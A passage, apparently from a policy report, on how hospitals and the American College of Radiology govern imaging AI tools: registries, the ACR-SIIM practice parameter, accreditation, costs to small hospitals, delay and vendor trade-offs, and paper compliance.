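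A registry could have warned every hospital still running the old version, but it would not have protected the first hospital to install the upgrade. To give that warning, the registry would have to record the scanner's software version, and someone would have to examine the results by version.

The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, records both equipment and software versions. At a conference in June 2026, Tessa Cook, the incoming chair of the college's informatics commission, said that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. The registry does not yet cover breast cancer detection, so it would not catch either test case.

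Whether 171 facilities are enough depends on the disease. Suppose 60 of them have two CT scanners each and use software that detects brain haemorrhage, with 20 facilities using each of three products. Each product then runs on 40 scanners. Six scanner models and three software releases make 18 configurations per product, with about two scanners in each. If a scanner does 5,000 head CTs a year and 2% show haemorrhage, the registry gets about 200 haemorrhages a year for each configuration, which is enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. For a configuration with two mammography devices that each image 3,000 women a year, the registry would get only about 34 cancers a year.

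### The ACR-SIIM practice parameter

In the United States, professional bodies have so far done more than regulators to set expectations for hospitals. In May 2026, the American College of Radiology's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI that the College wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) calls it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work.

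According to the American College of Radiology, the parameter advises practices to set up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each tool locally before use, monitor its performance with rules for when to stop using it, and protect patients' privacy. The College also expects members of the governance group to be impartial, so a vendor should not take part in decisions about its own product.

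For untested combinations, this means local testing with some monitoring, and the hospital does most of the work. It would probably have led a careful programme to notice the low scores on the Philips device. It helps less with an upgrade, because the duty to warn customers before a new version arrives applies to makers of AI software, not makers of scanners.

The parameter also leaves out AI that runs only on the scanner, such as software that speeds up an MRI or reconstructs a CT image. The reasons are practical: medical physicists already manage scanner quality, and a document covering every use of AI in radiology would be unwieldy. But AI-based reconstruction changes the images that later tools receive, as the 4% difference in measured hippocampus volume showed. A governance group that follows the parameter could approve, test and monitor a brain-measurement tool without ever learning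 that the MRI department had switched on AI reconstruction. A hospital can close this gap in its own rules by treating any new reconstruction method as a change to every AI tool that uses the images.

The parameter is guidance, so a doctor who departs from it has not necessarily given poor care, and the college warns against using it in litigation. In 2013, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat one of the college's technical standards as a national standard for who may perform a procedure. But a judge concurring in a 2003 Arizona appeal called published guidelines useful in deciding what duty a doctor owed. So although no inspector will enforce the parameter, it may gain some legal weight over time.

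### From recognition to accreditation

Accreditation adds outside review. On 1 December 2026, the college launched what it describes as the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. Reviewers will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme builds on the practice parameter and also covers some AI applications that the FDA does not regulate as devices.

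Ten sites are enough to find out whether reviewers can apply the standards consistently, but too few to show whether accreditation reduces missed disease.

The college has prepared for this since June 2024 with a less formal scheme called ARCH-AI, which it plans to retire once accreditation is in place. According to the American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI*, facilities earn recognition by working towards the scheme's requirements and attesting that they comply. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities take part. The average of about 44 facilities per system suggests that large organisations make up much of the total.

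The college's leaders said in 2025 that a new accreditation programme requires both wide use of the technology and enough qualified peer reviewers, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. If all 965 facilities applied and each were reviewed every three years, the college would have to complete about 320 reviews a year.

A three-year cycle would also be far too slow to catch an upgrade. On average, 18 months would pass between the upgrade and the next review, and a machine as busy as those in Grampian would image about 5,600 women in that time. Accreditation can protect those women only if reviewers make sure beforehand that the hospital monitors each machine's flag rate.

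The programme is voluntary, so the hospitals that most need a review may never apply. It could become compulsory, though. The college began accrediting mammography facilities in 1987, and five years later Congress required them to be accredited.

### Cost to small hospitals

The American College of Radiology describes monitoring through its Assess-AI registry as cost-effective, and one of its leaders calls ARCH-AI "low-cost" in Pearson's *ACR opens doors of AI quality-assurance center*. Both claims come from the organisation that runs the schemes. The registry's published fees support them, but only with respect to fees.

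Staff time is likely to cost more. If a small hospital spends half a day a month on each of three AI tools, checking the charts and following up alarms, that comes to 18 working days a year. A hospital with a part-time physicist may not have those days to spare, and acceptance tests and upgrades take further time.

Small hospitals should not be exempt, because they may well have the older scanners that vendors are least likely to have tested. They could instead rely on evidence from elsewhere, using a tool without their own accuracy study if a registry already held good results for the same scanner model, scanner software and AI version. They would still need to test their connections and count the scans the tool flags, which takes weeks and little money.

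### Delay to useful tools

Any arrangement that holds software back also withholds its benefits. In the retrospective part of the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54. A service that screens 40,000 women a year would screen 20,000 during a six-month wait for approval, and could miss the chance to find up to 36 cancers earlier. The true figure would be lower, since a second reader already finds some of these cancers and a radiologist might dismiss some of the software's flags.

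This is a serious objection to requiring years of local data on sensitivity, but a much weaker one to requiring a short silent trial. In the same study, such a trial revealed the excess recalls in about two weeks. Little was lost by waiting, because using the software with its original thresholds during that time would have created a great deal of extra work for the readers.

### Fewer vendors

Requiring evidence that is expensive to collect favours large companies. A vendor with thousands of customers can collect results for a rare scanner in weeks, while a new company with a better model may never get them. Strict lists would probably give large companies the greatest advantage. A public registry or a shared set of test images would reduce that advantage, because small vendors could use the same data.

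In August 2026, 12 US health systems formed a Diagnostic AI Consortium with the vendor Aidoc, and they plan to share what they learn about evidence and governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Twelve health systems using one vendor's products could quickly collect results for many scanner configurations, but the vendor has an interest in what they find. The consortium will be most useful to other hospitals if it publishes the results for each configuration, even when they are bad.

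If most hospitals run the same product, a harmful combination appears in the shared data sooner, but it also affects more patients before anyone acts. Blum and colleagues suggest that screening programmes move towards a single mammography device, which involves the same trade-off.

### Paper compliance

A hospital can have a governance group, a complete inventory and a signed test report and still not notice that the flag rate has tripled. Enrolment figures give some reason to worry about this, because far more facilities take part in ARCH-AI, which relies on their own statements, than send data to Assess-AI. The comparison is rough, since the counts come from different dates and some facilities may monitor their tools in other ways.

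Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking for results as well as documents. They could ask for last month's flag rate on each scanner, which a hospital that monitors its software can produce in minutes. They could also send a test examination whose header contains an unfamiliar scanner software version and see whether anyone responds. In Grampian, either check would have shown whether the hospital could detect the upgrade. The college can try both checks at the ten pilot sites before it decides how reviews will work.
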